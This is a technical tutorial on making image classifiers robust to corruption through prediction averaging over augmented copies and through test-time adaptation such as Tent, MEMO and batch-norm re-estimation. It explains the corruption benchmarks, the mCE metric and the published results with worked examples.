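# Prediction averaging and test-time adaptation for corrupted images

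## Image corruption, the two kinds of method and the benchmarks

Image classifiers are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They do well on pictures that resemble their training images and much worse on pictures altered by noise, blur, fog or an unfamiliar drawing style. ImageNet contains about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that modern classifiers have an error rate of 22% on ImageNet's ordinary test photographs and 64% on corrupted versions of them.

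Prediction averaging and test-time adaptation are two families of methods for recovering some of that accuracy after training, without labels for the test pictures. Prediction averaging leaves the classifier unchanged and averages its outputs over several altered copies of the same picture. Test-time adaptation uses the test pictures to change the classifier itself.

### One blurred photograph

Suppose a classifier trained on sharp photographs is given a photograph of a lighthouse, blurred because the camera moved. The classifier as delivered is called the source model. It outputs a probability between 0 and 1 for each class, and the probabilities add up to 1. The prediction is the class with the highest probability. If the source model gives 0.45 to "water tower", 0.40 to "lighthouse" and 0.15 to a third class, it narrowly misclassifies the lighthouse as a water tower.

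The blur is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and the images it has to classify. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) place corruptions under covariate shift, a change in how the images look. They distinguish this from changes in how often each class occurs and in which label belongs to which image. Both kinds of method depend on the correct label staying the same when an image is corrupted, as it does when a picture of a lighthouse is blurred.

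To average predictions, one first makes augmented copies of the photograph. An augmentation is a transformation that alters an image while leaving its class alone, such as a crop, a mirror flip or a small rotation. Developers routinely use augmentations to enlarge a training set; here they serve at test time. The source model classifies each of the $B$ copies $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_B$, and the average prediction is

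$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i).$$

For three copies of the lighthouse photograph, the network might give "lighthouse" scores of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50, and "water tower" scores of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.35. The averages are 0.50 and 0.35, so the answer is now right. *Greedy Policy Search* (Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice in deep learning to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who in 2012 averaged a network's predictions over random crops and flips. Averaging doesn't change the network, so the same source model classifies the next photograph.

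The alternative is to change the model before it makes a prediction. One way is to replace its normalisation statistics, the stored means and variances that many networks use to rescale their internal signals. Another is to take a gradient step on some of its weights, as in training. The usual training error can't be computed without labels, so the step has to reduce some other quantity, most commonly entropy.

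### Entropy

The entropy of a list of class probabilities $p$ measures how spread out it is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log p(y).$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With natural logarithms, it is about 6.9 when 1,000 classes share the probability equally. The average prediction for the lighthouse (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) has an entropy of about 1.00, while a more confident prediction (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of about 0.39.

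The formula doesn't use the true label, so one can compute entropy at test time, but it can mislead. A prediction of 0.90 for "lighthouse" has the same low entropy whether the image shows a lighthouse or a water tower. The case for lowering entropy is therefore empirical. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) tested corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and found that predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often and that entropy rose with stronger corruption. This tendency across many images doesn't guarantee that any particular low-entropy prediction is correct.

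The order of averaging and taking the entropy also matters. Suppose the model predicts "lighthouse" with probability 1 for one copy of the photograph and "water tower" with probability 1 for another. Each prediction has zero entropy, so their mean entropy is zero. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class, and its entropy, called the marginal entropy, is about 0.69. Marginal entropy is low only when the model confidently predicts the same class for the copies. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) lowers this quantity with one gradient step per image and then classifies the original, unaugmented photograph. Tent instead lowers the mean entropy of the predictions for a batch of different images.

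MEMO averages predictions over augmented copies of an image, but it is a test-time adaptation method because it changes the source model's weights before making the final prediction. Averaging and adaptation methods can share almost all their steps, and a method's name is not a reliable sign of which kind it is. The abbreviation "TTA" is even less reliable, because Molchanov and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use it for test-time augmentation, meaning prediction averaging, while much of the adaptation literature uses it for test-time adaptation. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao, 2024) covers more than 400 papers from that literature, so a search for "TTA" will find both kinds of method. Readers can tell which meaning applies to a "TTA" row in a results table by checking whether the method changes the model.

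### What data a method has access to

No method in either family uses test labels, but the methods differ a good deal in what they require. A reader who compares results without considering these differences can mistakenly attribute gains from extra data to the procedure itself.

Wang and colleagues use the term "fully test-time adaptation" for adaptation that uses only the trained model and unlabelled test images. Their definition excludes domain adaptation, which also needs the labelled training data, and test-time training, which adds a second, self-supervised task to the original training run. Someone who has downloaded a trained classifier usually can't use either of these methods.

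The remaining methods differ in how many test images they use for each prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) distinguishes adaptation on a batch from adaptation on a single instance, which it treats as a batch of size one. A batch can provide information that one image cannot. Low contrast in one foggy photograph might come from the fog or from the scene, but 64 foggy photographs of different things have mostly the fog in common. Tests on corruption benchmarks usually cover one corruption at one severity at a time, so every image in a batch is corrupted in the same way. Images from a camera in use may not be, and an application that has to respond immediately cannot wait for a full batch.

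The changes that adaptation makes to a model can be temporary or lasting. Episodic adaptation resets the model to the source model after each image or batch. Online adaptation carries the changes forward, so earlier batches affect how the model classifies later ones. Online results can therefore depend on the order of the images. Wang and colleagues shuffled their test images and gave every method the same order. When Zhang and colleagues ran Tent both ways on the same network, its gain on corrupted ImageNet images was nearly twice as large with online adaptation as with episodic adaptation.

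In its default online form, Tent makes its predictions for a batch before updating the weights, so each update helps only later batches. Under episodic adaptation, the reset would discard the update before any image benefited, so an episodic version has to run the batch through the model again after the update. Wang and colleagues also report an offline version that adapts on the whole test set before classifying it, which suits an archive of stored images better than a live camera.

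The experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which compare both families on the same networks, mix these settings:

| Method | What changes | Test images behind each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction averaging | Nothing | 1 |
| Single-image batch-norm adaptation | Normalisation statistics, mixed with the stored ones | 1 |
| MEMO | All weights, usually with single-image statistics as well | 1 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | Normalisation statistics | 256 |
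| Tent, episodic | Normalisation statistics, scales and shifts | 64 |
| Tent, online | Normalisation statistics, scales and shifts | 64, plus the effect of all earlier batches |

Zhang and colleagues point out these differences themselves. If online Tent outperforms prediction averaging in such a table, the result shows what Tent can do with a stream of similar images, but not that it is the better choice for a single photograph.

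### Corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard tests. For ImageNet-C they took the ImageNet validation photographs and applied 15 corruptions by algorithm:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
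- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, from 1 (mildest) to 5 (strongest), which makes 75 versions of the 50,000-photograph validation set, or 3.75 million test images. The same paper provides CIFAR-10-C, which applies the scheme to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. In their survey of corruption robustness, Wang and colleagues count 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, because it includes four that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for validation in ImageNet-C. Many papers use only the usual 15, so a reported CIFAR-10-C average may cover either set.

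Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the corruptions to be new to the model and discourage training on them. Prediction averaging raises the same issue at test time, since an augmented copy with altered contrast is close to one of the test corruptions. Zhang and colleagues make their copies with the AugMix augmentations, which leave out contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes and all noise and blur to avoid such overlap. Molchanov and colleagues include contrast and brightness among their candidate transformations. They acknowledge a slight overlap between the corruptions and the augmentations used in training, but argue that it does not favour their method over the others.

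Molchanov and colleagues also note that ImageNet-C images come already cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, whereas the usual cropping augmentations assume the full photograph. Cropping at test time therefore removes more of a picture that has already lost its edges. As a result, scores on ImageNet-C may understate how much averaging over crops could help with the uncropped images. This effect is unrelated to corruptions such as blur or fog.

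Synthetic corruption only approximates what happens in cameras. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and found that results on synthetic blur tracked results on real blur. This is decent support for the blur corruptions, but they did not run the same check on snow or noise.

### Renditions and selected photographs

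The same paper introduced ImageNet-R, 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's creators told annotators to accept only photographs, so most of these styles are unfamiliar to a model trained on it. Hendrycks and his co-authors searched Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid crowd workers to pick out the true examples, and had graduate students check the result. A ResNet-50, the 50-layer convolutional network that serves as the default source model in this literature, misclassifies 63.9% of the renditions and 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes. ImageNet-R has no severity levels. A batch drawn from it also tends to mix styles, so its images have much less in common than those in a batch of 64 foggy photographs.

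ImageNet-A contains uncorrupted natural photographs of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified. Two such networks classified ten crops of each candidate, and the researchers discarded the photograph if any crop was classified correctly or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% probability. For dragonflies, this filter reduced 81,413 downloaded pictures to 8,925, and a limit on repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452, from which the researchers picked 80 by hand. The finished set has 7,500 images, on which they estimate human accuracy at about 90%.

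This construction explains why Zhang and colleagues list their unmodified ResNet-50 at 100.0% error on ImageNet-A. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and his co-authors trained from scratch classified only 2.17% of the images correctly. No method can do worse than 100% error, so a small improvement on the original ResNet-50 is weak evidence that the method works. Averaging over crops is at a particular disadvantage on that network, because a photograph was included only if the network misclassified all ten of its crops. Stronger source models, or ones with a different architecture, give a more informative test. The photographs share no corruption, so a batch of them gives batch-based adaptation little to work with.

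### Mean corruption error

Results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are ordinary error percentages. For ImageNet-C most papers report mean corruption error, or mCE, in which lower is better. Fog at a given severity may hide an object more thoroughly than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. With $E_{s,c}$ as the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$,

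$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c.$$

A small example with two corruptions and invented error rates shows the arithmetic:

| Corruption | Model's errors, severity 1 to 5 (%) | AlexNet's errors (%) | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 30, 40, 55, 70, 85 (sum 280) | 65, 70, 80, 90, 95 (sum 400) | 70 |
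| Brightness | 25, 26, 28, 32, 39 (sum 150) | 45, 50, 55, 70, 80 (sum 300) | 50 |

The mCE is 60, while the model's plain mean error over the ten conditions is 43%. An mCE is therefore not a percentage of images, and it can exceed 100. The small network SqueezeNet scores 104.4, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50. Dividing by AlexNet's error also makes the same improvement count for less on corruptions where AlexNet did worse. Removing three percentage points of error at every severity lowers the brightness CE by 5 but the noise CE by only 3.75. Because the formula adds up the five severities before dividing, a gain on mild noise can hide a loss on severe noise.

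On CIFAR-10-C, researchers average the error rates over corruptions and severities without normalising them. This seems to be a matter of convention. Researchers customarily normalise by AlexNet's error rates on ImageNet-C, but they never adopted a reference network for CIFAR. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work.

Papers do not always follow this custom. Wang and colleagues report Tent's online result on ImageNet-C as a plain error of 44.0%, while Zhang and colleagues report theirs as an mCE of 54.4, so the ten-point gap need not reflect any difference in performance. Results on CIFAR-10-C can also be hard to compare, because papers may average over different severities. The Tent paper uses severity 5 alone and reports an average error of 40.8% for its unadapted 26-layer ResNet. Zhang and colleagues report an average error of 22.5% for their own unadapted 26-layer ResNet,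 and a different mix of severities could account for most of that difference.

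## Averaging predictions over augmented copies

Averaging predictions requires choosing the transformations, such as crops and mirror flips, and the number of copies. The source model then computes class probabilities for each copy, and the prediction is the class with the highest average probability.

Averaging doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it also works with a model whose interface returns only probabilities. The main drawback is the extra time. Predicting on thirty-two copies takes thirty-two times the computation of a single prediction, although a graphics processor can run many copies at once.

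Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton made ten copies of each photograph from five crops and their mirror images. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) tested a standard set of 30 copies, made from every combination of two flips, five crops and three zoom levels, and an expanded set of 128 that includes changes of colour and brightness. Others draw their transformations at random for each image, so two runs on the same photograph can give slightly different predictions.

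### Probabilities, logits and votes

A network's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

One can average the copies' logits before applying the softmax, average the probabilities after it, or count one vote per copy for its top class. Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it to add up to 1, so a single copy that gives a class almost no probability can bring that class's combined probability close to zero, even if the other copies favor it. Voting ignores how confident each copy is.

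The three rules can give three different answers, as with these invented predictions:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Copy 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Copy 3 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.32 | **0.38** | 0.30 |
| Softmax of averaged logits | **0.42** | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Votes | 0 | 1 | **2** |

The choice of rule rarely matters much for mild transformations. In *StableTTA*, Li, Cheng and Gu (2026) ran a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs with 32 flipped and cropped copies, and all three rules gave an accuracy of about 81.2%. The results differ more when the copies vary more. With random rotations, shifts, rescaling and shearing, AlexNet scored 52.7% with averaged probabilities, 52.1% with votes and 51.6% with averaged logits, all well below the 56.5% it scored without averaging.

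Taking the single highest logit from any copy seems worth avoiding. When Shanmugam and colleagues tried this with their expanded set, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.0%, while averaging raised it to 75.9%. They attribute the drop to neural networks' tendency to be confidently wrong. Their "mean" is an average of logits, whereas Molchanov and colleagues average probabilities, so anyone reproducing a published result should check which one it used.

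### When averaging changes the answer

Suppose the source model makes these predictions for an image and four augmented copies of it:

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaugmented image | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Copy 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Copy 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Copy 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Copy 4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Average of the four copies | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

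Averaging changes the predicted class from 1 to 2. This corrects an error if the image belongs to class 2 but introduces one if it belongs to class 1. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which has happened. Counting the unaugmented image as a fifth copy gives (0.38, 0.52, 0.10), which leaves the prediction at class 2.

The change in accuracy over a whole test set is therefore the share of predictions that averaging corrects minus the share that it makes wrong. Papers usually report only this difference. Shanmugam and colleagues counted both for several networks on ordinary photographs and found that averaging nearly always improved accuracy overall but also made many correct predictions wrong. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels that changed under the standard set were wrong after the change.

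The damage was systematic. Crops enlarge small and off-centre objects, so averaging over them pushed predictions from "palace" towards "dome" and could favour one of two objects in the same photograph, such as a piano and a trombone. The change counted as a correction only if it favoured the object that the ImageNet annotators had labelled. Crops also remove cues about size, which help to distinguish a leatherback turtle from a terrapin. In a set of flower photographs, crops improved predictions for roses, which the network could recognise by petal texture, but worsened them for bougainvillea, whose white stamen a crop can easily cut off.

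Shanmugam and colleagues responded by using labelled images to learn a weight for each transformation, or for each pair of transformation and class. This raised the accuracy of one small network on the flowers from 90.5% with plain averaging to 92.6%. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it gave 76.8%, slightly less than the 76.9% from plain averaging. The method also relies on the labelled images resembling the test images, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows the corruption in advance.

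### What the log loss guarantees

There is a mathematical argument for averaging, but it proves less than it first appears to. The log loss of a prediction is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the true class $y$. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that copy $i$ gives to the true class, and let $\bar{p}$ be the mean of these over the $B$ copies. If any $p_i$ is 0, the copies' mean log loss is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, use the fact that $\log a \le a - 1$ for every positive $a$, set $a = p_i/\bar{p}$, and take the mean over the copies:

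$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{p_i}{\bar{p}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}} - 1\right) = 0.$$

Rearranging gives

$$-\log \bar{p} \;\le\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \left(-\log p_i\right).$$

The log loss of the average prediction never exceeds the mean log loss of the copies, and the two are equal only when the model assigns the true class the same probability on every copy. This holds for each image, with any model and any transformations. Averaging is therefore at least as good, in log loss, as picking one copy at random is on average.

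But the alternative to averaging is usually the unaugmented image, and that prediction appears nowhere in the inequality. If the transformations make the image harder to classify, every copy can be worse than the original, and the average will then be worse too. In the worked example, the log losses are:

| True class | Mean over the copies | Average prediction | Unaugmented image |
|---|---|---|---|
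| Class 1 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| Class 2 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The average prediction has a lower log loss than the copies' mean log loss in both rows, as it must, but it has a lower loss than the prediction on the unaugmented image only in the second row. For any single image, averaging lowers the log loss exactly when the copies' mean probability for the true class is higher than the original's. Adding the original to the set of copies doesn't guarantee an improvement over the original alone, because the bound still involves the mean loss over the whole set.

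The inequality doesn't hold for accuracy either. Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the true class a probability of 0.51 on two copies and 0.05 on a third. The model is right on two of the three copies, but the average probability for the true class is 0.36, so the averaged prediction is wrong.

Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, reports a case where augmented copies gave worse predictions than the original images. He trained four models on each of three sets of medical images and averaged predictions over 50 copies with flips, rotations, crops, colour changes and blur. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. A ResNet-18 went from 87.0% to 55.4% on slides of colorectal tissue, and the only gain was from 74.2% to 75.8% on skin lesions. Replacing the original with a single augmented copy lowered accuracy by up to 43 points, and averaging over more copies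 recovered only part of the loss, which is consistent with the inequality.

These conditions are extreme because the images measure 28 by 28 pixels, so a 15-degree rotation changes a large fraction of each image, and the models were trained on unaugmented images. Medeiros mainly blames a mismatch with the models' stored normalisation statistics. That can't be the whole explanation, since the two models without normalisation layers also lost about 8 and 9 points on blood cells. I expect a model trained on the same transformations would lose much less, though the experiments don't include one.

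Including the original image in the average helped most when there were few augmented copies. With one copy, it reduced a small convolutional network's loss on the tissue slides from 37.0 points to 8.6. With ten copies, the original has only one eleventh of the weight, and most of the benefit was gone.

### Crops, AugMix and searched policies

Crops and flips are the usual choice, partly because most image classifiers were trained on them. They change a picture's framing but not its corruption. Averaging over crops can therefore cancel mistakes that depend on framing, but a crop of a foggy photograph is still foggy.

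AugMix makes more varied copies. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it for training, where it comes with an extra loss term that pushes the network to give similar predictions for an image and its altered versions. For prediction averaging, only the recipe for making images matters. To make one copy:

1. Start three separate chains from the original image. Each chain applies between one and three randomly chosen operations, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colour levels.
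2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and blend the results of the chains pixel by pixel.
3. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the result with the original.

In symbols,

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x).$$

With $m = 0.3$ and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the copy is 30% original image, and the chains contribute 35%, 21% and 14%. Applying many operations in sequence quickly makes a picture unrecognisable, but blending several short chains with the original gives variety while keeping the copy closer to the original. This blending happens in the pixels of one copy, before any predictions are averaged.

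A policy is the set of transformations used to make the copies, and a good policy can also be found by searching. The greedy policy search of Molchanov and colleagues starts with a pool of roughly 1,000 candidates, each a short sequence of operations at fixed strengths. It runs the source model once on labelled validation images under every candidate and stores the predictions. It then adds candidates to the policy one at a time, each time picking the one that most improves the averaged predictions, which requires no further runs of the network.

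Accuracy was too noisy to guide the search for a policy. Plain log loss penalises a policy for being over- or underconfident, even though a simple rescaling of the logits would correct that. Molchanov and colleagues therefore rescale the logits before computing the log loss. On CIFAR-100, a wide residual network reached 86.4% accuracy when this measure guided the search, compared with 85.7% when accuracy guided it.

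The search does need labels, but only for clean validation images and only once. The policies also transferred fairly well to other networks.

### Measured results on corrupted images

Molchanov and colleagues tested policies that they had found on clean images against the corruption benchmarks. The results date from 2020 and are still useful as a direct comparison of crops and flips with a searched policy. The CIFAR rows give mean error in percent with 100 copies, and the ImageNet-C row gives mCE with 20 copies:

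| Benchmark and network | No averaging | Crops and flips | Searched policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet110 | 10.93 | 9.92 | 9.44 |
| CIFAR-10-C, VGG | 11.65 | 10.07 | 9.72 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet110 | 35.31 | 33.54 | 31.88 |
| CIFAR-100-C, VGG | 36.80 | 32.97 | 30.85 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 67.3 |

On the small CIFAR images, crops and flips helped every network, and the policy found by greedy search helped more. Most of the benefit of crops and flips came from the first few copies. Averaging over five copies reduced the ResNet110's error on CIFAR-10-C from 10.93% to 10.22%, and averaging over 100 reduced it to 9.92%. A simpler search, which tunes one overall strength for random transformations, sometimes did as well as the greedy search. It did slightly better for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100-C, with an error of 26.4% compared with 26.6%.

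On ImageNet-C, however, crops and flips made the ResNet-50 worse, with an mCE of 72.3 for five copies and 70.1 for twenty. The same kind of averaging had raised the network's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 79.2% to 80.6%. ImageNet-C images are already cropped, and Molchanov and colleagues did not adjust their crop and zoom settings for this. That is a more likely cause than the corruption, since crops and flips did help on the corrupted CIFAR images, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the corruption from the effect of cropping twice.

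Molchanov and colleagues were surprised that strong augmentation of already corrupted images worked better than conservative crops and flips. Training with strong random augmentations (and, for the ResNet-50, AugMix as well) had prepared their networks for this. When they trained networks with crops and flips only, accuracy on clean images dropped quickly as the test-time transformations became stronger. The greedy search then selected the unchanged image much more often, and the transformations it did select were roughly half as strong. A strong policy found for a heavily augmented network is therefore unlikely to suit an ordinary source model.

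### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

Removing blur and noise from a set of augmentations doesn't make it independent of a benchmark that contains blur and noise. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various augmentations, none of them motion blur, and tested the networks on motion blur. The geometric augmentations helped a great deal, but the colour ones didn't help. This is probably because each training image, as in AugMix, was made by overlaying several shifted versions of a picture, which makes it look blurred.

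To measure this, they recorded how each transformation shifts a network's internal features on average, then took the distance between each corruption and the closest of many sampled augmentations. Across 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions.

They also built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that are far from those of ImageNet-C by a similar measure. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on both sets, 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new one. Training with AugMix reduced the error by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and by 5.3 on the new set. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, reduced it by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on the new set. So AugMix provides some general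 robustness, while most of Patch Gaussian's apparent robustness was specific to ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues test models on both sets in their survey of corruption robustness.

Mintun and colleagues studied augmentation in training, not prediction averaging. Their result still affects how to interpret an averaging experiment, because the source model's training can make it tolerant of both the test corruptions and the augmented copies. The ResNet-50 used by Molchanov and colleagues is such a model. A gain from averaging on ImageNet-C would be more convincing if it also appeared on the dissimilar set.

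### The size of the gains in recent work

Li and colleagues put the usual gain from averaging at less than two percentage points on ImageNet, for between 5 and more than 100 times the computation. Their own tests with 32 flipped and cropped copies, averaging the probabilities, fit this:

| Network | No averaging | Average of 32 copies |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-50, recent training recipe | 80.9% | 81.2% |
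| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 81.1% | 81.4% |

The same paper also reports much larger gains, up to about 91% for the ResNet-50, from blending the test image with other images in its batch. ImageNet's validation photographs are stored class by class, and Li and colleagues read them in that order in batches of 16, so on average 92% of a batch belonged to one class. The other images therefore gave a strong hint about the label. Using that hint could be legitimate for a burst of photographs of one object, and Li and colleagues say the method depends on such conditions. The gains do not apply to a single photograph or a shuffled test set.

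Their second method is more widely applicable. It runs most of the network once, crops the internal feature map instead of the image, and averages the logits from the crops. This took an older ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 77.5% with about 0.01% more computation. Li and colleagues compare this with 77.2% for ten ordinary crops, but that figure is from the original ResNet paper and so comes from a different trained network. ConvNeXt, a more recent family of convolutional networks, gained around 0.1 points, and one of the EfficientNet models lost 0.3 points. Despite the "test-time adaptation" in the paper's subtitle, neither method changes the model's weights or its normalisation statistics. These tests all used uncorrupted photographs.

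Some evidence suggests that averaging can help on corrupted images in ways that top-class accuracy doesn't measure. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) studies classifiers that output a set of possible classes, large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. Smaller sets are more useful. With a ResNet-50 and four of the ImageNet-C corruptions, combining predictions over augmented copies gave smaller sets at every chosen rate, and the sets contained the right class no less often. This result is empirical and covers only four corruptions, because conformal prediction offers no formal guarantee when the test images differ from those used to set it up. It suggests that averaging can improve the ranking of the plausible classes even where it adds little to accuracy.

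## Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

Unlike prediction averaging, batch-norm adaptation changes the source model, but only the means and variances stored in its batch-normalisation layers. These statistics describe the training images and can be wrong for corrupted ones, so the method re-estimates them from test images, without labels or gradients. Tent also re-estimates them and adds gradient updates, and part of MEMO's gain comes from the re-estimated statistics.

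### What a batch-normalisation layer computes

Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel so that the next layer receives values in a familiar range. For an activation $x$ in a channel with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the output is

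$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned weights, and batch-norm adaptation doesn't change them.

During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for each batch, over all images and positions. In the last layers of a ResNet-50, where each channel is a 7-by-7 grid, a batch of 256 images provides 12,544 values per channel, while a single image provides only 49. At test time, the layer normally uses running averages stored during training, so the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

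Batch-normalisation statistics stored during training work at test time as long as the test images resemble the training images. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, compared the statistics of different batches in one layer of a ResNet-50. Two clean batches of different photographs had similar means and variances, while a clean batch and one with Gaussian noise differed considerably more, even when they showed the same photographs.

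Suppose a corruption changes every activation in a channel from $x$ to $ax+b$, with $a>0$. The mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$. Normalising with these new values gives

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

which is what the layer would have computed for the clean image. New statistics therefore cancel this kind of change exactly. Real corruptions fit the description only roughly, and no rescaling can bring back detail that blur has erased.

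### Mixing stored and measured statistics

Statistics from a few images are unreliable, because they depend on what the images happen to show. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix them with the stored ones. For $n$ test images,

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N\mu_s + n\mu_t}{N+n}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \frac{N\sigma_s^2 + n\sigma_t^2}{N+n},$$

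where $s$ marks the stored values, which have a weight of $N/(N+n)$, and $t$ the measured ones, which have a weight of $n/(N+n)$. The prior strength $N$ is the number of test images that the stored statistics count for. With $N=0$ the layer ignores them, and with a very large $N$ the source model stays as it was.

For an example with invented numbers, take a channel that responds to brightness, with a stored mean of 1.0 and a stored variance of 4.0. Fog makes pictures brighter and flatter, so the measured mean is 2.7 and the measured variance 2.3. The last column shows what becomes of an activation of 4.0 before the layer applies $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

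| Setting | Weight of the test images | Mean | Variance | Normalised activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics only | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| $n=1$, $N=16$ | 1/17 | 1.10 | 3.90 | 1.47 |
| $n=256$, $N=256$ | 1/2 | 1.85 | 3.15 | 1.21 |
| Measured statistics only | 1 | 2.70 | 2.30 | 0.86 |

This activation is 0.86 standard deviations above the average for foggy images, but the source model normalises it to 1.5. Re-estimating the statistics with one test image barely corrects this error, while using 256 images corrects a little under half of it.

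The correction takes a single forward pass. At the first batch-normalisation layer, the program computes each channel's mean and variance over the test batch, mixes them with the training statistics, and normalises. It then does the same at each later batch-normalisation layer, using the corrected activations from the layers before. With $N=0$, switching these layers to training mode is enough. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test images first so that each batch contains a mixture of classes.

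Schneider and colleagues also analyse the choice of $N$ with a simple statistical model. For the mean of one channel, the expected squared error is

$$\left(\frac{N}{N+n}\right)^2(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2 + \frac{n}{(N+n)^2}\,\sigma_t^2.$$

The first term is the error from keeping outdated statistics, and the second is the sampling noise in the new ones. Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives $N=\sigma_t^2/(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2$. The best $N$ is therefore 16 if the mean has moved by a quarter of a standard deviation, and 1 if it has moved by a whole one. A ResNet-50 has more than 26,000 normalised channels, which shift by different amounts, so a single $N$ for all of them is a compromise.

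### Gains on ImageNet-C

Schneider and colleagues divided the 50,000 images for each corruption and severity into batches of $n$, and classified each batch with statistics measured on that batch. They chose $N$ using ImageNet-C's four validation corruptions. The mCE of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 65.0 with batches of eight, and to 62.2 when the statistics came from all 50,000 images. Its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6% and 50.7%, respectively.

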